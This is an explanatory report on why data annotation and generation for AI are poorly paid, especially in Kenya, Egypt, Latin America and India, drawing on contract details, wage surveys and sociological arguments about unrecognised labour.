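# Why data annotation and data generation for AI are paid so little relative to their value, especially in the Global South

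## What data work is and what it means to call it underpriced

Data work is the human labour behind the datasets that AI developers use to train and test their systems. It consists of data annotation, which is labelling, ranking or checking existing data or a model's outputs, and data generation, which is producing new material such as written answers, voice recordings, photographs or videos. Data workers live all over the world, but much of the routine work goes to low- and middle-income countries (the Global South), where many earn one or two dollars an hour. Researchers, journalists and unions often say that this is far too little for what the work produces. Judging that claim requires knowing what the workers do, who sets the price, and what to compare it with.

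### The tasks

The classic example is road traffic. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) describes workers who label each element in street images for self-driving cars as a pedestrian, a bike and so on. They mark each element with one of a few standard shapes: a point, a rectangular box, a polygon that follows the object's outline, or a cuboid, which also records depth. The software tools that *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) compares offer most of these shapes. A box takes a couple of clicks but a polygon around a cyclist can take dozens, which matters a good deal when workers are paid per image.

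Other annotation work deals with text. According to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AI system learns to write an autopsy report only after people have sorted and annotated thousands of pieces of material. For chatbots, much of the work is judging answers. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list of such tasks: picking the better of a model's outputs, scoring outputs against set criteria, and attacking the model to find safety weaknesses. To pick the better output, a worker reads two answers to the same question and clicks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the chatbot to score well with that second model.

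Data generation covers an even wider range of tasks. Some workers read sentences into a phone or upload photographs. A Brazilian woman told Casilli's team that she had asked a neighbour to help take the pictures a platform wanted. Lawyers and physicians write problems that current models get wrong, along with reference answers and marking schemes. The investment-research firm Sacra estimates that experts at Mercor, a company that recruits such specialists for AI labs, earn more than $85 an hour on average. Pay for data work therefore varies by a factor of fifty or more, and most of the argument about underpayment concerns the lowest-paid jobs.

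Data work overlaps with content moderation, the screening of what people post online. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) points out that moderators' decisions also become training data for automated filters. The same outsourcing firms often do both kinds of work.

### From the developer to the worker

One unusually well-documented labelling job was outsourced by OpenAI to workers in Nairobi. In late 2021 OpenAI wanted labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to train a detector that would keep such text out of ChatGPT's answers and help clean the training data of later models. It signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm that employed labellers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, worked out the prices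 from internal documents, payslips and interviews with four employees.

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Most of the group of about three dozen workers were junior labellers, whom Sama paid a basic 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. They got roughly $70 more because the material was explicit, plus commission for speed and accuracy. After tax, they earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. The quality analysts who checked their work could earn up to $2.

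OpenAI and Sama agreed on the contract price, and Sama then decided how much of it to pass on to workers. OpenAI told Perrigo that paying the workers was Sama's responsibility. Sama said that the $12.50 had to cover infrastructure, salaries, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, and that workers could take home between $1.46 and $3.74. On Perrigo's figures, workers took home 11 to 16 per cent of what OpenAI paid. The other 84 to 89 per cent covered tax, supervision and office costs as well as any profit for Sama, but Perrigo does not separate overhead from profit.

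This division of responsibility is common. *Decoding Alignment* quotes a statement in which Anthropic describes outside data work platforms as "responsible for engaging and managing data workers" on its projects. A developer that buys data work this way can truthfully say it does not set anyone's wage, although its contract price limits what the vendor can afford to pay workers.

Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. Most of the labellers moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. In November 2026 Sama was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors described in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026).

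Sama was a vendor, a company that sells annotated data and hires the people who make it. Pidoux and colleagues count 17 major vendors operating across 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. Human managers run these workplaces, whereas software does most of the managing on platforms, which are websites that hand out tasks to registered and usually self-employed workers.

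The two can also be combined. Microsoft runs a task platform, the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), which workers reach through vendors such as Clickworker, Appen or OneForma that handle registration and payment. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) quotes a worker whose UHRS earnings stayed with Clickworker for 39 days, then went to PayPal, and could not reach the worker's card until the start of the next month. With this many companies involved, workers may not know whom they are working for. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) reports that Kenyan labellers on the Remotasks platform did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a large American data supplier.

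The chain between client and worker can be much shorter. Sacra estimates that Mercor passes 60 to 70 per cent of its gross revenue to its contractors. That share is not directly comparable with Sama's, because it is measured before the contractors pay tax and Mercor has no office full of supervisors, but overhead alone may not explain the whole difference.

### What a piece rate comes to per hour

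Platforms mostly pay by the piece. A buyer posts a task at a set price, say 5 cents for labelling one image, and workers accept or decline it. If each image takes 90 seconds, a worker labels 40 in an hour and earns $2.00.

That is the rate while working. Effective hourly pay divides earnings by all the time spent, including the time nobody pays for. Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Whose Ground Truth?*, cite a 2015 survey of crowdworkers by the economist Janine Berg, which found 18 minutes of unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, for every paid hour. The worker in the example now spends 1.3 hours to earn $2.00, and the rate drops to $1.54. Rejected work lowers it again. A buyer on many platforms can refuse a finished task, pay nothing and still keep the data, and 94 per cent of Berg's respondents had at some point done work that was rejected or went unpaid. If one task in ten meets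 that fate, the $2.00 becomes $1.80 and the effective rate $1.38. As a formula:

effective hourly pay = (price per task × tasks per paid hour × share accepted) ÷ (1 + unpaid hours per paid hour)

Buyers may not know that the hourly pay is so low. Denton and colleagues note that some platforms let buyers enter only a price per item, with low defaults, and show no hourly figure. A buyer who guesses that the image takes a minute will believe that the task pays $3.00 an hour.

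Salaried labellers also have an implicit piece rate. Three Sama employees told Perrigo that managers expected 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 250, a labeller has just over two minutes for each. At $1.32 an hour, the worker earned 5 to 8 cents a passage. If OpenAI paid $12.50 for each hour a labeller worked, it paid 45 to 75 cents a passage. Sama said the quota was 70 passages a shift. At that quota and the lowest wage Sama gave, the worker earned 19 cents a passage and OpenAI would have paid $1.61.

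### Too low compared with what?

The lower limit on any wage that both sides would accept is the worker's reservation wage, the least that person will work for. It depends mostly on what else is on offer. In Venezuela, where inflation has wrecked local salaries, Casilli and colleagues found that even poorly paid tasks priced in hard currency compare well with local jobs. Reservation wages there are therefore low.

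The upper limit on the wage is the marginal revenue product, which is what one more hour of the work adds to the buyer's revenue. If an extra hour yields 40 labels and each brings in another 15 cents, the marginal revenue product is $6. With a reservation wage of $1, any wage between $1 and $6 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the argument is over where in that range the wage falls. Supervision and equipment also have to come out of the $6, so the real ceiling is lower. The limit can be low even when the data is essential, because a company that couldn't sell its product without labelled data might still gain almost nothing from the millionth label.

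People who call data work underpaid may be using any of three standards, and a wage can meet one but not another.

Data work can be called underpriced if it pays less than the law requires or a household needs to live on, though this can be hard to establish. Kenya had no universal minimum wage when Sama did its work for OpenAI, but a receptionist in Nairobi was entitled to $1.52 an hour, more than the junior labellers Perrigo described took home. In a statement reported by the trade publication BigDATAwire, however, Sama said that it paid 26,600 to 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323) a month, over twice the Kenyan minimum and well above a living wage.

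Many platform workers have no legal minimum wage because the law treats them as self-employed. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, adopted a treaty on platform work, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026). Human Rights Watch called it a major step in *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The treaty covers online work and requires states that ratify it to guarantee the minimum wage to platform workers who are employees. For platform workers who are not employees, states need only "give consideration" to doing the same. The treaty takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it cannot bind any state before June 2027.

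Wages in different countries can be compared at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices. Market rates show what the buyer pays, so they are the right choice for asking whether the buyer is getting the work cheaply. To ask whether somebody can live on the pay, it is better to use purchasing power parity, because it shows what the worker can buy. If a basket of goods that costs $1 in the United States costs 40 cents in Nairobi, then $1.50 in Nairobi buys as much as $3.75 would in the United States.

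Sama seems to have used neither when it told reporters that a comparable American wage would be $30 to $45 an hour. Its monthly pay works out to between $1.08 and $1.66 an hour for a 45-hour week, so the American figures are about 27 times as high. Price differences cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. The company may have been estimating what an American would need to earn to rank as high among American earners as its workers do among Kenyan earners, but that comparison reflects Kenyan incomes more than Sama's pay.

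Data work can be called underpriced when some workers are paid less than others for the same task, even if all of them earn a comfortable living. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a comparison by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, covered roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026. For a typical kind of work, the highest-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much per hour as the lowest-paying one. Rates in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. These categories are broad, so part of the gap must come from differences between the jobs.

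One standard compares the wage with the value the work adds, or its marginal revenue product. This is the hardest standard to check, since buyers do not publish that figure and may not know it. OpenAI's contract with Sama priced an hour of labelling, including supervision and everything else, at $12.50, so OpenAI presumably expected that hour to be worth at least that much to it. But the price does not show how much of the value came from the labeller and how much from the organisation around the labeller.

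Pay can meet one standard and fall short of another, as it did for the Egyptian workers whom Raymond and colleagues surveyed. They averaged $1.22 an hour, slightly above the $1.01 that the survey team gives as the national average. Yet they earned only $58.76 a month from platforms, against a monthly minimum wage of about $147, because they spent just 12.3 hours a week on them. Nearly half had another job, so the monthly comparison makes some of them look worse off than they were. One respondent said that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad. If so, the Egyptian pay fell far short of the same-task standard, but the claim comes from one person. None of these figures measures what the work was worth to the companies that bought it.

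Explanations for the low pay fall into four groups. Sociologists such as Casilli argue that the industry treats the work as unskilled and peripheral, and so pays little for it whatever it contributes. A more conventional labour-market explanation is that far more people want these tasks than there are tasks available, and many will accept very little. Others blame the buyers and intermediaries, who in their view have enough power over workers to hold pay below the value of the work. The fourth view is that the work is not underpriced, because an extra hour of routine labelling adds little to a buyer's revenue, and the wage reflects that even if nobody could live on it.

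## What data workers in low- and middle-income countries earn

In surveys, routine data work in low- and middle-income countries pays roughly $1 to $2 an hour. That is often more than the local hourly minimum wage, but platform workers usually earn less than the monthly minimum because few of them get close to full-time hours. Most of the surveys are small, and they recruited people in very different ways, so their results depend on who answered.

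### Kenya

The newest figures come from WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data, ran the survey with the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group with about 1,100 members, and received 57 voluntary, anonymous responses. By the time of the survey, Meta had ended its contract with Sama and more than 1,000 people had lost their jobs. Nine in ten respondents were worried about the future.

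In the month before the survey, women earned an average of 21,850 shillings (about $170) from their main platform or employer, and men 26,107 (about $200). Kenya's minimum wages do not cover these workers, so WageIndicator adjusted their pay for hours worked and compared it with the minimum for similar jobs. By this measure, 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum, which is better than the OpenAI contract would suggest. Men earned more but were less likely to earn the minimum for their hours, so their extra income probably came from working longer. Some men reported 229 paid hours in the month, about 53 a week.

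WageIndicator also applied a stricter test, the Living Tariff, which is its estimate of what a self-employed person must earn to cover living costs plus work costs such as insurance, internet access and power. The sample was split about evenly between men and women. Two in ten men, or five or six people, reached the tariff, and no women did. It is a fair standard for somebody labelling images at home, but it probably overstates what an employee needs if an outsourcing firm provides the desk, electricity and internet connection.

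Women did an average of 20 unpaid hours a month, and 28 per cent of men reported unpaid work such as training, administration and dealing with possible clients. For someone paid for 45 hours a week, 20 unpaid hours a month lower effective hourly pay by about 9 per cent. WageIndicator does not say whether its minimum-wage comparison includes unpaid hours. If it doesn't, some workers counted as earning just above the minimum wage actually earn less than it.

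Pidoux and colleagues surveyed Kenyan data workers and content moderators, and 58 people answered their question about pay. They report that 72.4 per cent earned $500 a month or less, compared with a national average of $590. The true share in their sample is probably higher, because the published figure seems to omit the five people who earned less than $100. Nine respondents earned more than $500 and two would not say, which leaves 47 of the 58, or 81 per cent, earning $500 or less.

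The nine best-paid respondents had all worked for Sama, but so had the lowest earners. Rank or project may therefore have mattered as much as employer. Seven of the eight people from Majorel, another outsourcing firm, earned between $251 and $500. That is more than the WageIndicator averages, possibly because Pidoux and colleagues reached more moderators and at least one manager.

### Egypt

Raymond and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample by posting an Arabic questionnaire as a paid task on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024. They collected 639 complete and 308 partial responses, and later held focus groups with about two dozen workers.

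The Egyptian platform workers earned an average of $1.22 an hour, which is above the national average of $1.01 and further above the minimum wage. Egypt's average salary is about $195 a month, which at $1.01 an hour implies about 193 hours of work. Over the same hours, the monthly minimum wage of $147 comes to 76 cents an hour, so platform work paid about 60 per cent more than the minimum. This may slightly understate the difference, because it compares 2024 earnings with a 2025 salary figure.

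Raymond and colleagues do not say whether the $1.22 an hour accounts for unpaid time. Respondents' 12.3 hours a week and $58.76 a month work out to about $1.10 an hour, which is close enough to suggest that the team divided earnings by all the time people spent on platforms. If so, the $1.22 already accounts for time spent searching for tasks and doing work that was rejected.

Most respondents made far less than the average of $58.76. Nearly half had earned under $30 in the previous month, while 4 per cent had earned over $300. Three in four said they relied on platforms to pay their bills. For 47 per cent, total household income was below 8,000 Egyptian pounds ($169) a month, not much more than one minimum wage.

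### Latin America

Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, used nearly the same questionnaire in Brazil, Argentina and Venezuela. They too recruited through paid tasks, on Microworkers in all three countries and also on Clickworker in Argentina and Venezuela. They report monthly earnings rather than hourly pay.

| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
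|---|---|---|---|
| Years of survey | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2021–22 |
| Responses | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |
| Minimum wage, per month | $174 | about $256 | not given |
| Average wage or income, per month | $614 | $524 | $138 |
| Did more than 20 tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |
| Data work is the main income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |

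Of the three countries, only Brazil has figures that allow an estimate of hourly pay. Respondents there worked about 15.5 hours a week for their $112 a month, or roughly $1.67 an hour. Tubaro and colleagues say that respondents' average household income, $359, was about 1.4 times the minimum wage, which implies a minimum wage of about $256 a month. Platform workers therefore earned 44 per cent of the minimum wage in a little over a third of full-time hours. The pattern is the same as in Egypt, though a few people with high earnings or long hours pull up both averages. A single person in Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo or Belo Horizonte, where slightly over half of the respondents lived, needed about $1,038 a month to cover living costs, about four times the minimum wage.

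In Argentina the work is mostly a sideline. About a third of respondents earned almost nothing, and 55 per cent put the money into savings. They wanted dollars because inflation was reducing the value of their peso wages.

Venezuelans depend on the income much more, and 68 per cent spent it on necessities. Since $70 is only half the average Venezuelan wage, platform tasks can compare well with local jobs only on hourly pay, or when the local job pays well below the average. Even the average wage would not buy a household's basic food.

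In a smaller and newer survey, *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) asked 30 annotators in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela whether they received their pay. Half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently, and 71.4 per cent had two or more jobs. Some must have skipped the question about jobs, because 71.4 per cent is not a possible share of 30 people. Mushro, who lists the annotation company Sapien AI as an affiliation, found respondents through online worker groups and their contacts between May and August 2025.

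Mushro also gives Venezuela's minimum wage as $2.40 an hour, which is probably a monthly figure with the wrong label. A full-time worker on that hourly rate would make over $400 a month, three times the average wage that Tubaro and colleagues report. Anyone who accepts the hourly figure will conclude that Venezuelan platform workers earn far below the legal minimum.

### The ILO's figures for 2017 and 2022

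The ILO's surveys are older but cover many more countries. *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018) reports on 2,350 usable responses from a 2017 survey of workers on five task platforms. *Development of AI* (Rani, Gobel and Dhir, 2024) uses the responses from people in developing countries who did AI-related tasks, including labelling, transcription and content moderation. It also reports on 2022 surveys in India and Kenya that covered both platforms and outsourcing firms.

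| Hourly earnings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries, platforms, 2017 | $2.1 | $1.2 |
| India, platforms, 2022 | $3.7 | $1.7 |
| India, outsourcing firms, 2022 | $2.2 | $2.0 |
| Kenya, platforms, 2022 | $1.1 | $0.8 |
| Kenya, outsourcing firms, 2022 | $1.1 | $1.1 |

The median worker at an outsourcing firm earned 18 per cent more than the median platform worker in India and 38 per cent more in Kenya. Mean earnings at outsourcing firms, however, were the same as on platforms or lower. Rani and colleagues call this surprising, since one would expect an office job to pay better than piecework open to the whole world. A minority of high earners raises the platform mean, especially in India, so the median is a better guide to what an ordinary worker earns.

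Data workers' pay of $1.10 an hour in Kenya is 28 per cent less than the $1.52 minimum for receptionists in Nairobi. For a 45-hour week, it comes to about $215 a month, close to what men reported to WageIndicator four years later. The national average of $590 a month is about $3 an hour for the same hours, nearly three times the data workers' rate, although this average may leave out the informal jobs that many Kenyans do.

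Rani and colleagues give no Indian wage for comparison, but data from Berg and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what Indian data workers' pay buys. Indians on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large task platform, earned an average of $2.53 an hour in 2017, or $8.38 after adjustment for purchasing power, about 3.3 times as much. At the same ratio, the $2.00 median at Indian outsourcing firms buys what about $6.60 would buy in the United States. By that measure, India's data workers do much better than the dollar figures for Kenya or Egypt would suggest for the industry as a whole.

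Raymond and colleagues compare their Egyptian average with an ILO figure of $4.43, which they mistakenly describe as the average for developing countries. Berg and colleagues give $4.43 as the average for all workers on the five platforms, including Americans on Mechanical Turk, who made $8.51. The $4.43 average covers only paid time. With unpaid time included, the average is $3.31 overall and $1.33 in Africa.

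With the corrected baseline of $1.33, hourly pay fell to $1.22, a drop of 8 per cent in seven years before adjusting for inflation. The original baseline of $4.43 would imply a drop of nearly three-quarters. Raymond and colleagues' own conclusion that hourly rates have been "frozen" fits the $1.33 baseline far better. Even this comparison is rough, because the 2017 survey had fewer than 60 respondents in Africa and only four in Egypt.

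### Why monthly income is low when hourly pay is not

Monthly income also depends on how many hours of work people can get, and most platform workers get few. At $1.22 an hour, an Egyptian worker would need about 120 hours a month, or 28 a week, to earn the monthly minimum wage. The average respondent worked less than half that many hours.

Some of them may not have wanted more hours, since almost two-thirds of those with another job held it full-time. But in the 2017 survey of platform workers, 98 per cent of African respondents and 91 per cent of those in Asia and the Pacific said they would like to do more of this work. Across all regions, respondents wanted an average of 11.6 more hours a week, and 58 per cent said there were not enough tasks.

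Tasks also arrive at inconvenient times because clients in North America and Europe post them during their own working day. As a result, more than a quarter of the Brazilians whom Tubaro and colleagues surveyed started work in the early morning. Mushro describes a woman in Caracas who logs on at 4 a.m. and finds no tasks left if she is 15 minutes late. Someone in her position is on call for much of the day but may be paid for only an hour of it.

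Income therefore swings from month to month. Raymond and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a person's monthly earnings divided by their average. Someone who earned $40, $50 and $60 in three successive months would score below 25 per cent, while someone who earned $60 in one month and nothing in the other two would score well over 100 per cent. In the Egyptian sample, the largest group scored above 100 per cent. The team counted missing months as zero, which overstated volatility for people who had earned money in a month they left blank.

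Unpaid time lowers hourly earnings further. Berg and colleagues found that for each paid hour, workers spent 20 minutes on searching, qualification tests and other unpaid activities. The relative loss was largest where pay was already low. Counting unpaid time reduced median hourly pay on Microworkers by more than a third, from $1.60 to $1.01, and the median for American workers on Mechanical Turk by a quarter, from $7.50 to $5.63.

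Employees of outsourcing firms usually have full-time hours, so when their monthly income is low, it is because their hourly rate is low. According to GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development ministry that draws on earlier investigations, bonuses can make up 50 to 70 per cent of total pay, and workers who miss their targets can lose these bonuses. Some must also work unpaid overtime to meet quotas. A basic wage or advertised salary is therefore a poor guide to what these workers take home in a given month.

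Some workers also have to pay to collect their earnings. One Egyptian worker bought a post office card because banks no longer dealt with PayPal. The card cost 120 pounds (about $2.50, or two hours' work at the average rate), plus about 15 pounds every three months. In the same survey, 120 people said they used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to collect what platforms owed them. Some workers who answered the 2017 ILO survey complained that they received gift vouchers they could not use.

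Exchange controls can reduce workers' earnings far more than fees do. In Argentina in 2022, the informal rate for dollars was on average 98 per cent above the official one, so a worker who brought earnings in through an ordinary bank would have received about half as many pesos as someone who sold the same dollars informally. Argentine workers therefore use virtual wallets and cryptocurrencies, which takes some financial skill. Tubaro and colleagues suggest that the complexity of getting paid is one reason Argentines do not do more data work.

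### Education

Most of these workers have more education than the tasks require. Seventy per cent of the Egyptian respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 57 per cent in the ILO's worldwide sample of 2017. Most of WageIndicator's Kenyan respondents also had a bachelor's degree. Rani and colleagues found that over half of the AI workers they surveyed in India, and 40 to 50 per cent in Kenya, had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. An Indian annotator who labelled CT scans told them she relied mainly on the biology she had learned in class 10.

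The presence of so many graduates affects which local wage makes a fair comparison. The minimum wage is a low standard for an engineer, and pay well above it may still be far below what a graduate would normally expect. But a graduate salary is a useful comparison only if graduate jobs exist. Rani and colleagues attribute the large number of graduates to a lack of well-paid work. In Egypt, only 81 of 666 respondents had a job that employers would usually regard as high-skilled alongside their platform work. One focus group member wondered whether to leave an engineering degree off the profile in the hope of getting more tasks.

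### Who the surveys miss

No list of the world's data workers exists, so researchers cannot draw a random sample of them. Tubaro and colleagues say that notions of statistical representativeness "hardly apply". Most researchers have posted their questionnaires as paid tasks, which reach people active on a platform at the time. This misses workers who gave up because the pay was too low and workers with enough well-paid tasks to ignore a questionnaire. The first omission raises the measured average and the second lowers it, and there is no way of telling which effect is larger.

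Pay also varies by platform. Most respondents in the Latin American and Egyptian studies came from Microworkers, which had the lowest median pay of the five platforms in the 2017 survey once unpaid time was included. The averages from those studies may therefore describe the lower-paid end of the market, and they do not include the lawyers and physicians who earn tens of dollars an hour.

Berg and colleagues' Mechanical Turk sample had the opposite bias. They admitted almost only Americans and Indians, and only people who had completed at least 500 tasks with a 95 per cent acceptance rate, which excluded beginners. Across all platforms, they discarded 48 per cent of African responses and 18 per cent of North American ones, mostly because respondents failed attention checks. This was reasonable quality control, but it left few Africans in a survey that researchers still cite for African pay.

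Much of the work in these surveys is only loosely connected to AI. Just 8 per cent of the ILO's respondents in 2017 worked on tasks associated with training AI, while 65 per cent answered questionnaires or took part in experiments. Raymond and colleagues count liking and sharing social media posts as data work because recommendation systems learn from it. An average that includes paid likes may be a poor guide to what someone earns for outlining cyclists in street images. Rani and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting AI tasks, but they do not report their sample sizes or say whether unpaid time is included.

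Employees of outsourcing firms are harder for researchers to reach than platform workers, and many have signed non-disclosure agreements. Almost all pay figures for these employees come from India and Kenya. GIZ reports that the Philippines has tens of thousands of content moderators working for Western platforms, yet the ILO's 2017 survey had ten respondents there, all on task platforms.

There is also very little evidence about how pay has changed over time. Indians on Mechanical Turk had median earnings of $1.66 an hour in 2015 and $1.67 in 2017, including unpaid time. Rani and colleagues' median for Indian platform workers in 2022 was $1.70, though they may have covered other platforms and may have left out unpaid time. These figures suggest that pay hardly changed in seven years. None of these surveys covered comparable workers before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they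 can't show whether the boom that followed raised workers' pay.

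## The case that pay is low because the work goes unrecognised

One explanation for the low pay is that hardly anyone treats data work as real work. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, 2025) develops this argument furthest. Casilli applies it both to annotators who earn a dollar or two an hour and to web users who label photographs for free, because he thinks platforms treat neither group as workers.

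### Work that passes for something else

Platforms depend on people's time and knowledge, but they call those people participants, consumers, contributors or guests, and almost never staff. Unlike staff, participants have no claim to a set wage, so a platform can offer them a few cents or nothing, however much their activity adds to the product.

Casilli finds the same pattern in work from long before the internet. In the 1970s feminists such as Mariarosa Dalla Costa, Selma James and Silvia Federici argued that housework supplies employers with workers but goes unpaid because society sees it as an act of love. Around the same time Dallas Smythe argued that television and radio audiences also work, because broadcasters sell their attention to advertisers. The audience gets free programmes but no share of the money. Companies have also handed jobs to their customers, who now assemble their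 own furniture and print their own tickets. Platform users do some of each kind of work and, unlike a television audience, they also produce posts, ratings and labelled images that can train an AI system.

Whether people count an activity as work depends partly on how much they know about it. The sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss, on whom Casilli draws, argued in 1999 that an occupation gains standing when others can describe its methods, its achievements and the problems that need its expertise. If nobody describes them, the occupation stops looking like real work. Large computer networks make this more likely because they pass tasks to people the customer never sees, so the machine appears to have done everything.

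The legal scholar Jethro Lieberman coined the term "inconspicuous production" in 1970, playing on Thorstein Veblen's "conspicuous consumption", which means spending to display status. Lieberman observed that jobs have a part the public sees and a part it doesn't. A lawyer argues in court but also files evidence, and a cook announces that a dish is ready but spends far longer chopping. Casilli extends the idea to anything productive that goes unnoticed, inside a job or outside one. In his view, AI takes over the visible part, and the remaining human work becomes harder to see and less likely to be paid.

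Lieberman thought that machines could do the routine chores, but Casilli thinks that such chores are often the hardest to automate because they depend on context and common sense. His example, from a 2020 paper on a language model's limits, is a question about how many feet fit in a shoe, which current models answer easily. The argument about pay doesn't depend on whether he is right about automation, though, because work can go unrecognised even if a machine could eventually do it.

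A better-known term is "ghost work", from a 2019 book by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) describes it as the undervalued human labour behind the automation of websites and apps. Ghost work is a kind of job, whereas inconspicuous production is part of every job and of many activities that aren't jobs. All of an annotator's work on Mechanical Turk is ghost work, but the inconspicuous part, in Casilli's sense, is mostly searching for tasks, training and chasing payments. A food courier isn't a ghost worker, but maintaining the bicycle is inconspicuous production. Inconspicuous production can therefore include the activity of unpaid users, which ghost work mostly leaves out. But because it applies to lawyers, couriers and annotators alike, it cannot by itself explain why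 only some of them earn a dollar or two an hour.

### Data people produce without knowing it

The clearest cases of unrecognised production are unpaid. One is reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) explains that the original version showed users two words, one already known and one from a scanned book that text-recognition software had failed to read. If a user typed the known word correctly, the system accepted them as human and treated their other answer as correct too. People transcribed over 440 million words this way, with accuracy above 99 per cent. Later versions asked users to pick out objects in photographs, and Casilli lists image search and Waymo's self-driving cars among the products that could benefit.

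*Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of how long people take to solve reCAPTCHAs, estimates that people had spent 819 million hours solving at least 512 billion of them since 2009. That time is worth $6.1 billion at the study's figure for the American minimum wage, $7.50 an hour. (The federal rate is $7.25, which gives $5.9 billion.) On the study's assumptions, about 250 billion of the tests produced a label. At the Google price it quotes, $35 to $129 per thousand labelled items, selling the whole set once would bring in $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion.

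At ten seconds each, a thousand answers take 2.8 hours, so those prices work out to $13 to $46 per hour of solving. At that rate, unrecognised work would be worth many times what data workers in Kenya or Egypt earn. But the estimate assumes 100 million tests a day for 14 years. It also counts every answer as a separate sale, although a reliable label usually requires matching answers from several people.

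*A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (2021) describes how hCaptcha's puzzles label images for other companies' machine learning datasets. hCaptcha pays the website owner for each puzzle a visitor solves, while the visitor gets access to the page but no money. The buyer, hCaptcha and the website owner all know that the answer is worth something, but the visitor goes unpaid because only the website owner has an agreement with hCaptcha.

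Many other activities produce training data as a by-product. Williams and Miceli point out that chatbot users who click a thumbs-up are doing checks that companies would otherwise pay annotators for. They also describe Amazon delivery drivers whose vans carry cameras made by Netradyne. Footage of the drivers helps train the systems that monitor them, but neither their job descriptions nor their consent forms identify them as AI trainers.

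People whom a company calls volunteers sometimes win money through lawsuits. In the 1990s, tens of thousands of volunteers moderated chatrooms for the internet company AOL. According to Pidoux and colleagues, a class action ended in a $15 million settlement in 2011, which would have been less than $1,000 each if shared among all the volunteers.

### From unrecognised to underpaid

Unlike web users, paid annotators know they are working and have agreed to a rate of pay. The argument about their pay has three steps, each of which needs its own evidence: data work contributes a great deal to AI products, the industry does not recognise that contribution, and workers are therefore paid less than it is worth.

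Unnoticed activity is not always productive. In the paper *Dazed & Confused*, only about a fifth of the newer reCAPTCHA tests led to an image puzzle. In the rest, the user only ticked a box, which labels nothing, although it may help Google track people for advertising.

A large total contribution also doesn't imply a large contribution per hour. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that preparing and evaluating data takes up to 80 per cent of the time spent on AI model projects. This shows that the work is necessary and that there is a lot of it, but not what one more hour is worth. Companies may use so many hours because each one is cheap.

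The most important step in this argument is the last, from unrecognised to low-paid, but being invisible to the public can't be enough to make pay low. A lawyer's filing is as inconspicuous as anything in Lieberman's examples, yet the lawyer's fee covers it. Chatbot users see no more of the physicians who write training problems than of the labellers in Nairobi, yet specialists at Mercor earn over $85 an hour on average, by Sacra's estimate.

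A defender of Casilli's view could answer that platforms split the chores off from a job and price them separately. The lawyer's client pays for the whole case, while an annotator gets a few cents for drawing a box around a cyclist. That may well be part of the explanation, but the specialists also work on separate tasks. They earn more either because buyers recognise their skill or because few people have it, and we can't tell which from the pay gap alone.

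### How concealment could hold pay down

Concealing the work can lower wages only if it changes what workers can demand or what other options they have. It might do so in several ways.

The best-documented way this work goes unrecognised is that workers often lack the legal status of employees. Those whom a platform classes as participants or independent contractors often have no minimum wage and no employer to bargain with. It is harder to establish how much this lowers their pay. In the ILO's 2022 surveys, the median employee of an outsourcing firm earned more than the median platform worker in both India and Kenya, but the two groups may have done different work. Kenyan outsourcing employees still earned a median of only $1.10 an hour, so a lack of employment status explains at most part of the low pay.

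Secrecy could keep workers from finding out that they are underpaid. Tighanimine and colleagues helped five former content moderators at Sama and Teleperformance, a large French outsourcing company, to use the EU's data protection law, which lets people demand a copy of the personal data that a company holds on them. Both companies first answered that Kenyan law applied, then gave partial replies when the workers pointed to the companies' European operations. Four workers obtained a contract or appointment letter. The two from Sama also received copies of the confidentiality agreements they had signed, which nobody had given them when they were hired.

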